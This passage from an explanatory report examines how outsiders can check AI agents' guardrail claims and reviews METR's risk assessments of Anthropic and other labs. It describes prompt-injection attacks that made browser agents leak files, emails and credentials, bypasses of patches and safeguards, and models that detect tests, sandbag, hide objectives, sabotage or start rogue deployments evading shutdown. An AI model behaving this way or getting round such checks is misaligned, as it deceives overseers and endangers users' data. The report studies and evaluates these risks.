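The decision concerned only a preliminary order and the evidence available at that stage. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon can still restrict its customers through its terms of service. The ruling did not give agents a general right to look like human visitors. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

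The case then returned to the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The appeals court's opinion, quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), describes how Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon's own logs record which pages the user's browser requested, but the instructions behind those requests are in Perplexity's records, which could therefore matter to the outcome.

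Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, from its store. Website owners can most easily block agents that identify themselves, which gives developers a commercial reason not to identify theirs. An agent that looks like Chrome is harder to block without also turning away human customers.

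## Guardrails: what outside testing can refute and what it cannot confirm

An agent's guardrails limit what it does once it is inside a shop or an inbox. Users can see some of them working in an ordinary session, such as approval prompts, stop buttons, and permissions that keep the agent out of certain tools or accounts. Others matter only in rare or hostile conditions, such as when a web page contains a planted instruction or a customer asks for help with a fraud. Claim 6 on the Quillon page, that the agent always asks before it pays, describes a control that users can see. Most customers will never knowingly encounter the prompt-injection attacks in Claim 7, which says Quillon blocks 99% of them.

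Developers document visible controls more often than defences against prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, but documented injection defences for only seven.

| Guardrail | Example claim | What an outsider can do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent has a setting that makes it ask before it pays. | Switch it on and try a purchase | 1 |
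| Approval prompt | The agent always asks before it pays. | Look for one payment without a prompt | 2 |
| Stop button | The user can stop the agent at any time. | Press stop at many moments in many tasks | 2 |
| Tool permissions | The agent cannot open files on the user's computer. | Look for one file that it opens | 2 |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The agent never obeys instructions planted in a web page. | Look for one that it obeys | 2 |
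| Resistance to prompt injection | The agent blocks 99% of attacks (no test set named). | Ask to see the company's attacks and results | 3 |
| Refusal of harmful tasks | The agent never helps with fraud. | Look for one request that it helps with | 2 |

Visible controls can also fail under attack. The security company Zenity reports in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* that one of its attacks on Anthropic's browser extension worked even in the mode that asks before acting. Another security firm, Trail of Bits, got past human approval protections in three agent platforms. Seeing the approval prompt appear in 50 ordinary purchases therefore doesn't show that it will appear when a web page is designed to prevent it.

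### What Perplexity and OpenAI told users

Browser agents have had more outside testing than most agents because anyone can install one and point it at a web page they control. Perplexity described four layers of defence for Comet. In one, according to a summary by Evoke Security (2025), Comet asks the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email or placing an order. In another, it notifies the user when it detects something suspicious. Perplexity has also added a side panel that shows each step the agent takes, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*.

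The AI Agent Index describes the confirmations differently. Staufer and colleagues write that Comet proceeds autonomously once the user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations. Both descriptions of Comet date from December 2025. An ordinary customer could have checked which was right by asking Comet to send a few emails and place some small orders.

BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector for planted instructions, is harder to assess. The Decoder reports a 91% detection rate but doubts that such systems can provide comprehensive protection. That figure covers one layer of defense against one set of test attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the Comet browser as a whole resists them.

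OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the safeguards that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described at the time. They included a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode to keep the user aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. OpenAI had also built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Users can try both modes, but only OpenAI has the records that would show how quickly it blocks an attack.

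Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI announced that it had trained a model to look for ways to attack the browser agent. This uncovered a new class of attacks, so OpenAI retrained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it published no attack success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

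### What researchers found in Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits in April 2025 to test Comet before its launch. The testers showed that a malicious web page could make the assistant hand over the user's private emails. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published only in February 2026, quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, as saying that the work helped the company close the gaps before launch. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues had reported "None found" for third-party testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits had already tested it.

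Other researchers soon found more. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be gone by 13 August. Brave published its findings a week later, then tested further and found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with that kind of attack.

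On 22 October 2025, Zenity reported that Comet could leak files from a user's computer, and Perplexity rated the flaw critical. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* adds that in one version of the attack Comet warned the user only after the data had left, and in another it gave no warning at all. These results refute any broad reading of Perplexity's promise to notify users.

Perplexity responded on 23 January 2026 with a hard-coded rule in the browser that blocked the agent from local files. Such a rule should be more dependable than training a model to be careful. According to a timeline in a forum copy of *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity found a way around it four days later, Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed that patch on 13 February. Zenity's later summary mentions two bypasses but the timeline has only one, so the other probably came after the confirmation.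 Zenity wrote that each fix "closed the exact route disclosed and missed the behavior underneath".

Both testers had commercial reasons to publicise these flaws, since Brave competes with Perplexity and Zenity sells protection for agents. However, Perplexity acknowledged both reports and issued fixes, so the testers are unlikely to have invented the flaws.

### Atlas and the other browsers

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, university researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy, which has protected web users since 1995, stops one website from reading another's content, so a malicious page cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. An agent that can read both pages may carry information between them. In browsers where the agent can do this, the user's protection is only as strong as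 the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Researchers carried out a complete attack on Atlas in its agent mode, using test sites and no real users' data. Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome met the preconditions for a similar attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate one on them. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found, in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), that existing products frequently violate the same-origin policy, both in harmless everyday use and under attack.

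Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt-injection attack, although the published paper demonstrates an attack on Atlas. Sources disagree on who else declined. The researchers' page names Firefox, but also lists it among the companies that never replied. The University of Washington names Perplexity, which is probably correct.

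In June 2026, the security vendor LayerX announced that a single attack had made six browsers and plug-ins leak login credentials from a test account. According to LayerX's account, as reported by Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch failed, and three smaller companies did not respond.

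### Whether outsiders could confirm the fixes

An outsider who has found an attack can repeat it after the fix. If the attack still works, the fix has failed, as Brave and Zenity each showed within days. If the attack no longer works, the developer has blocked it on that version, but a slightly different attack may still work. Even a trivial change can affect the result; a minor correction to the wording of one of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet made it fail.

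Outsiders could not do even this much with most of the attacks behind OpenAI's December update, because OpenAI found them internally and published only a demonstration. Its attacking model could also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outsiders. OpenAI presents this access as an advantage over criminals, but independent testers lack it too. An outsider's failure to break Atlas is therefore weaker evidence of its security than a failure by OpenAI's own attacking model would be, and OpenAI has not published how often that model fails.

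Everyone else depends on what the tester chooses to publish. Willison noted in October 2025 that a second report from Brave left it unclear whether the companies had fixed the flaws it described. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) does not name the affected products, because their developers declined to coordinate disclosure. A customer cannot use that report to decide which browser to avoid. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, by contrast, published their prompts and test pages, so other researchers can repeat the comparison on newer versions.

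Limiting what an agent can reach offers more assurance than training it to resist manipulation. The University of Washington's account says that browsers whose agents had fewer permissions were generally safer, and that the least risky, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited. An agent without access to a user's email cannot leak it, however persuasive the attack. But outsiders still have to test whether the limit holds, as the Comet patches showed. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode after researchers bypassed it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that the flaw had let them extract chat data.

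### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes Quillon attempt 300 purchases and sees an approval prompt every time. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough for 300 trials to have missed it. Statisticians set a limit on it as follows:

1. If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
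2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If Quillon then makes a million purchases for its customers, up to 10,000 unapproved payments would be consistent with the test result. The tester would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million. Those trials would cost $900,000 at Quillon's advertised price of $0.30 per task, not counting the purchases.

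The trials must also resemble what customers do. Running the same ten purchases 30 times each gives 300 trials but provides little information about other shops or other ways of paying.

Claim 7 gives a rate, so a single successful attack does not refute it. If Quillon blocks 99% of some population of attacks, a tester who draws 300 at random should expect about three to succeed. Seven or more would succeed only about 3% of the time, so that result would be reasonable grounds for rejecting the claim. But Quillon's page does not define the population. Quillon's developer could answer that the tester's attacks were unusually difficult, and nobody could settle the argument without seeing the attacks on which the 99% figure is based.

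### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound applies only if future inputs come from the same population as the test inputs. Ordinary shopping may come close to meeting this condition, but attackers violate it by looking for inputs on which the agent fails and then using those.

A 1% failure rate could mean that every planted instruction works once in 100 tries, or that one instruction in 100 always works and the rest never do. A random test cannot easily distinguish these cases, but in the second, an attacker who finds the right instruction succeeds every time. Zenity Labs points out that attackers can practise on their own accounts as many times as they like until an attack works reliably. The victim's agent may encounter it only once.

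Even if a filter's catch rate stays fixed, an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of getting through. If a filter caught 91% of attacks and each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, ten attempts would give the attacker a 61% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.91¹⁰).

Public competitions imitate this kind of persistence. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes one that the security company Gray Swan hosted in 2025. Participants tried to make agents built on 22 models break stated rules in 44 simulated workplace scenarios, for example by disclosing private data. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. For most of the forbidden behaviours, participants succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

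A developer could truthfully advertise the first result as "resists 96% of attacks", while a bank would probably care more about the second. The models are now old, so neither figure describes current products. The competition still tests claim 7 better than a fixed list of attacks would, because many skilled people adapted their attempts to each agent's defences. It could refute a claim that an agent is secure, but a competition with no successful attacks would show only that its participants failed in the time they had.

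### Versions, settings and recognised tests

A test result also applies to a particular version of the agent, and an unannounced update could fix a flaw or reintroduce it. Chaikin and Sahib date each retest, so readers know when each result was obtained. Quillon's 99% figure is given without a date or version.

Test results also depend on the settings used. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Atlas with and without its agent mode, and demonstrated the attack only in agent mode. They ran every browser on a Mac and chose Claude as the model in Firefox. Someone who uses Windows or a different model may have more or less protection.

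The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished test settings from real use. Such a model could be more careful during a test, much as some cars detected emissions tests and polluted less while they ran. Testers can make this less likely by using realistic accounts and tasks, but passing the test does not prove that the model failed to detect it.

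### Permission to test

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a researcher's attack on their own account can look just like a criminal's attack. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose the account needed for the test or face a lawsuit. These risks discourage people who could refute a guardrail claim more than they discourage criminals, who have little reason to care about the terms.

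In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so the paper suggests that companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet applicants. This would also prevent a company from admitting only friendly researchers.

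US law gives testers partial protection. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity, to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing testers or closing their accounts, and research on a model's bias or harmful advice may not count as security research.

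Researchers also asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in October 2024, largely because it attributed the researchers' difficulties to the platforms' rules rather than to the ban. It reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

For now, much depends on each company's policy. Staufer and colleagues found that developers of 18 of the 30 indexed agents run a bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws. These programmes are useful, but the company decides which flaws count, and a tester who reports a flaw outside its rules may get no protection. A page like Quillon's could make claims 6 and 7 much more credible by linking to a promise that customers may test them.

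### Hidden objectives

Better access to the product would still not show whether a model has a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one can leave no sign of it in the record.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument on this point, introduced earlier, can be put in terms of odds. After a test, the odds that the model has a hidden objective are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

chance of a clean record with a hidden objective ÷ chance of a clean record without one

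If concealment is perfect, both chances are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many tests are run.

A model may not conceal a hidden objective perfectly, however. If it gives itself away in 1% of trials, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them undetected. A clean record would then cut the odds that the model has such an objective to about a twentieth of what they were. Testing can therefore provide evidence that a model is not a clumsy deceiver, but it gives little reassurance about a model that recognises tests well. Nobody can tell from the record alone which kind of model they tested.

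Supporters of behavioural testing point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators accept limits on risk that rest partly on tests. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics restricts the conditions an aircraft can meet. Developers don't yet have a comparable description of how an AI agent might fail.

### Evidence from inside the model

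Their proposal is to add evidence from the model's internal computations. In a pilot, the developer would begin with a claim that someone can test, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons in a certain setting. It would then supply three pieces of evidence besides the refusal rate:

1. **A probe.** This is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt calls for the refusal. It must score at least 0.95 on new examples, which means that it ranks a relevant prompt above an irrelevant one 95% of the time.
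2. **An intervention.** The developer identifies the parts of the model that produce the refusal and shows that refusals fall sharply when it disables them.
3. **A comparison over time.** The developer shows that the internal pattern appeared during safety training and was not already there.

An independent checker would reproduce all three inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, so the developer could keep the model's weights secret. The checker and the developer would agree on a fixed computing budget in advance. The checker would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

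A blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu cite gives some reason to expect this to work. Teams with tools for reading a model's internals did much better at uncovering a planted hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. But the organisers planted an objective they knew how to create, and a real one might look different.

Seth and Sankarapu consider parts of the pilot feasible today for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They call the intervention aspirational for models with 405 billion or more, because sealed environments cannot yet run it at that scale without prohibitive cost. The comparison over time also requires a copy of the model from before safety training, which companies may be reluctant to provide. Someone could reproduce a probe's result and still misunderstand what the probe detects, and a developer could train a model to produce the expected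 pattern without making it safer. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but does not rule it out.

The pilot also wouldn't directly verify that a model has no hidden objectives, because it accepts only claims that a checker can decide on a set of examples. It would establish whether internal evidence is reproducible at all. If it isn't, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that regulators ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weak evidence for broad ones. They would reconsider their position if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence did no better than well-designed behavioural tests.

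### Narrower claims

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about whether a model has a particular ability, and for limits on bias or on errors under specified conditions. One success proves an ability. Testing a limit on errors takes more trials, but a tester can draw them from a defined population.

Many guardrail claims could take this form. Quillon's developer could replace "always asks before it pays" with a statement that version 3.2, under its default settings, asked for approval in all 300 test purchases at 50 named shops. If the company published the tasks and kept that version available, an outsider could repeat the test for about $90 plus the cost of the goods. The statement would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on similar purchases, and it would not cover hostile web pages. But it would move from grade 2 to grade 1, because an outsider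 could confirm it as well as refute it.

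## Red-teaming and risk assessments: METR's reviews of AI companies

Few customers will attack an agent hundreds of times before they buy it, so developers cite tests done by others. Claim 8 on the Quillon page is typical: independent experts red-teamed the agent before release, and the company fixed every serious flaw they found. The claim leaves out who the experts were, how long they worked, which version they tested, what access they had, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's consent. It could be true whether the testers were two freelancers who spent a weekend using a customer account or ten specialists who spent two months with access to the source code.

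Without these details, a reader can't conclude much from a clean result, which may reflect only a few days' work, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The right to publish matters too. For example, customers had to wait ten months to read about Trail of Bits' tests of Comet.

### Six things a test report should state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers to list what a report on an AI evaluation should include. It then scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on each item in the list, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive).

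| Item | What the report should state | What the 20 reports stated |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 12 described expertise, 3 background |
| Scope | What they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result out of date | Average score 1.25; none stated what would make the result out of date |
| Method | The set-up and how to interpret the scores | All gave at least a general overview |
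| Access and resources | The kind of access, computing power, time and funding | 7 specified any of this |
| Integrity | How the company chose the auditors, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 3 gave any details |
| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to submit corrections | 4 covered checks before publication, 5 gave a route for corrections |

Even the three reports that gave details on integrity mostly described people hired as a human comparison group, not the auditors. No report earned full marks for access or integrity, and METR's three all scored zero on integrity. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the tests. The newest report dates from February 2025, so practice may have improved since. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for disclosure of the auditors' access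 and resources.

Claim 8 includes almost none of this information, and it belongs at grade 3 (checkable with granted access). If Quillon's developer named the testers and let them speak freely, an outsider could at least confirm that the test took place. Checking that the developer fixed "every serious flaw" would still require the full list of findings, the reasons for each severity rating, and the results of retests.

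### METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report

METR, the nonprofit that ran the 2025 experiment on AI coding tools, now describes the terms of its reviews in much more detail. In most of the work covered here, a company writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk of a certain kind, and METR examines whether the evidence supports the argument, which is not red-teaming in the strict sense.

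METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is about the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in code or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible.

The review took just over two months. METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by an Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which gave readers an outside assessment of passages they could not see. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, and identified the few that mattered to its own conclusions.

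Documents could not answer every question, so METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. It worked as follows:

1. METR wrote down ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend.
2. Anthropic stated whether it could confirm each one and briefly explained its answer. METR asked the company to make the answers available to its employees.
3. METR requested more detail on five subjects, some of them prompted by the answers.
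4. METR sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers.

METR assumed that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR was assessing, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. METR could not establish either by testing the finished model, because they depend on what happened during training and what Anthropic's staff noticed. METR also assumed that Anthropic had withheld nothing researchers would consider essential. No inspection can fully confirm this, since METR would have to know what it had not been told.

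METR had managed to interview only one employee, a volunteer, by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on ten assumptions. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, so readers don't know which assumptions the company confirmed.

At least one of Anthropic's answers was wrong. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning regardless of what it then does. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This correction depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again and admit the mistake. METR could not directly verify another important input, Anthropic's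 estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

A checklist still has advantages over a general assurance that a model is safe, because it commits the company to specific statements that an employee may recognise as false or a later investigation may contradict. But the answers are still grade 3 for the public, and some were close to grade 5 (self-report only) for METR.

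METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant ones in an earlier version, mainly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. This review led to no changes, and METR understood that its purpose was to protect confidential information rather than to approve METR's conclusions.

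### Reviews that keep the first version

When a company revises its report after criticism, the final review looks more favourable. In March, METR (2026) addressed this problem by publishing separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing response as a "no". Readers could hardly have found that error without seeing the individual responses.

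METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR recommends that readers use its original review, not the one that anticipates Anthropic's corrections.

Few companies would want an outside reviewer to publish that their evidence is inadequate, so this review is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. But even here METR did not check everything that Anthropic had left out of the public version. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the internal tests, monitoring and survey, which the report relied on heavily.

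### The pilot with four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself instead of reviewing a company's answer to a question the company had chosen. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down.

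A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it, and a review tied to a product launch would miss that use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of whole companies are much more promising for this kind of risk than one-off assessments at release.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

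Some of METR's evidence still came from the companies' own statements. For example, METR thought that reading a model's reasoning would probably reveal misbehaviour, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Outsiders cannot check those statements, and METR does not describe inspecting the training records.

The public report opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This is useful to readers, but METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any mention in the report.

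Companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. METR would not have named a company that left, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The company with the worst private report would have had the strongest reason to withdraw. The findings therefore apply only to the four companies that stayed, and may make the industry look better than it is.

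METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it reports that this influenced the design of the pilot, including these terms, and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

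Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, but the decision not to invite comparisons is harder to justify from the point of view of customers, who have to choose between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and has recommended clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a proposal for regular assessments of AI developers. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three parts:

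- **Alignment:** METR would analyse the developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control:** it would analyse whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Research acceleration:** it would analyse how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress.

All three require internal records. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information,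 and it decides what falls into them.

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the following three weeks, and their terms differed considerably.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under the old terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but its conclusions stayed the same.

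The other two, published on 5 November, drew on much more private information. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

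METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. This sounds broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement. The work may have begun under different terms, or the categories may be wide enough to cover nearly everything.

Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had little access, but a great deal when METR had much more. A reviewer who has seen only one document has little confidential information to reveal. Deeper access can therefore improve the evaluator's judgement while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

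Access to a company's confidential reports can reveal uncertainty that its public statements understate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in its public August report, said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure but conveyed less of the uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

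METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Financial auditors compare accounts with established rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra would rather companies publish the evidence so that others can develop standards from it. The November redactions strengthen this argument, since outside researchers cannot improve a method without seeing what it was applied to.

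Anthropic argues for keeping some information secret because it could help malicious actors or because, like details of computing power and training, it is commercially sensitive. Leaks are a real risk, as METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but protecting a lead over competitors is a weaker public justification than preventing a cyberattack. Anthropic's explanation of the November redactions refers to other developers.

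### How much assurance the reviews provide

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, whereas at lower levels they can mainly assess a particular system.

AAL-1 describes best practice as of January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

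METR's reviews fit these descriptions roughly as follows.

| Assessment | Main basis | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic's report, internal documents, checklist answers and one interview | AAL-1 |
| Pilot, February to March 2026 | Tests of internal models and private information from four companies | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | One internal report | AAL-1 at most |
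| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Extensive private data on one subject | Near AAL-2 for access, but not for breadth |

Employee-like access could eventually support a full AAL-2 audit if METR used it to examine the company as a whole. None of these reviews comes close to AAL-4. METR says its 2025 practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. METR has shown that its process can catch mistakes, but an honest company that makes mistakes is much easier to assess than one that invents its answers.

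Three contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues worked at METR. The paper's levels are a sensible standard, but METR's staff helped design them.

### Money, scope and the cost of refusing

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Companies give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Most of its money comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that much funding, METR can afford to lose a client more easily than a small consultancy could.

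METR cannot easily do without access to the companies it reviews. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied.

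This doesn't establish that METR's findings are wrong, and the critical review in May suggests that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. METR's account of the pilot is better evidence for Gyges's concern, because it describes how the pressure affected decisions about which redactions to contest and which comparisons to avoid. Readers would not otherwise have noticed these decisions.

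Anthropic also regards independence as essential. It says in its announcement that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of this test. A team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools seems less likely to meet the operational part, although Anthropic might define operational dependence more narrowly.

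METR has controlled the scope of some reviews but not others. In the reviews of risk reports, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had chosen, so a risk that Anthropic left out could easily go unnoticed. METR chose the question in the pilot and proposes to do so in its regular assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria, and that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

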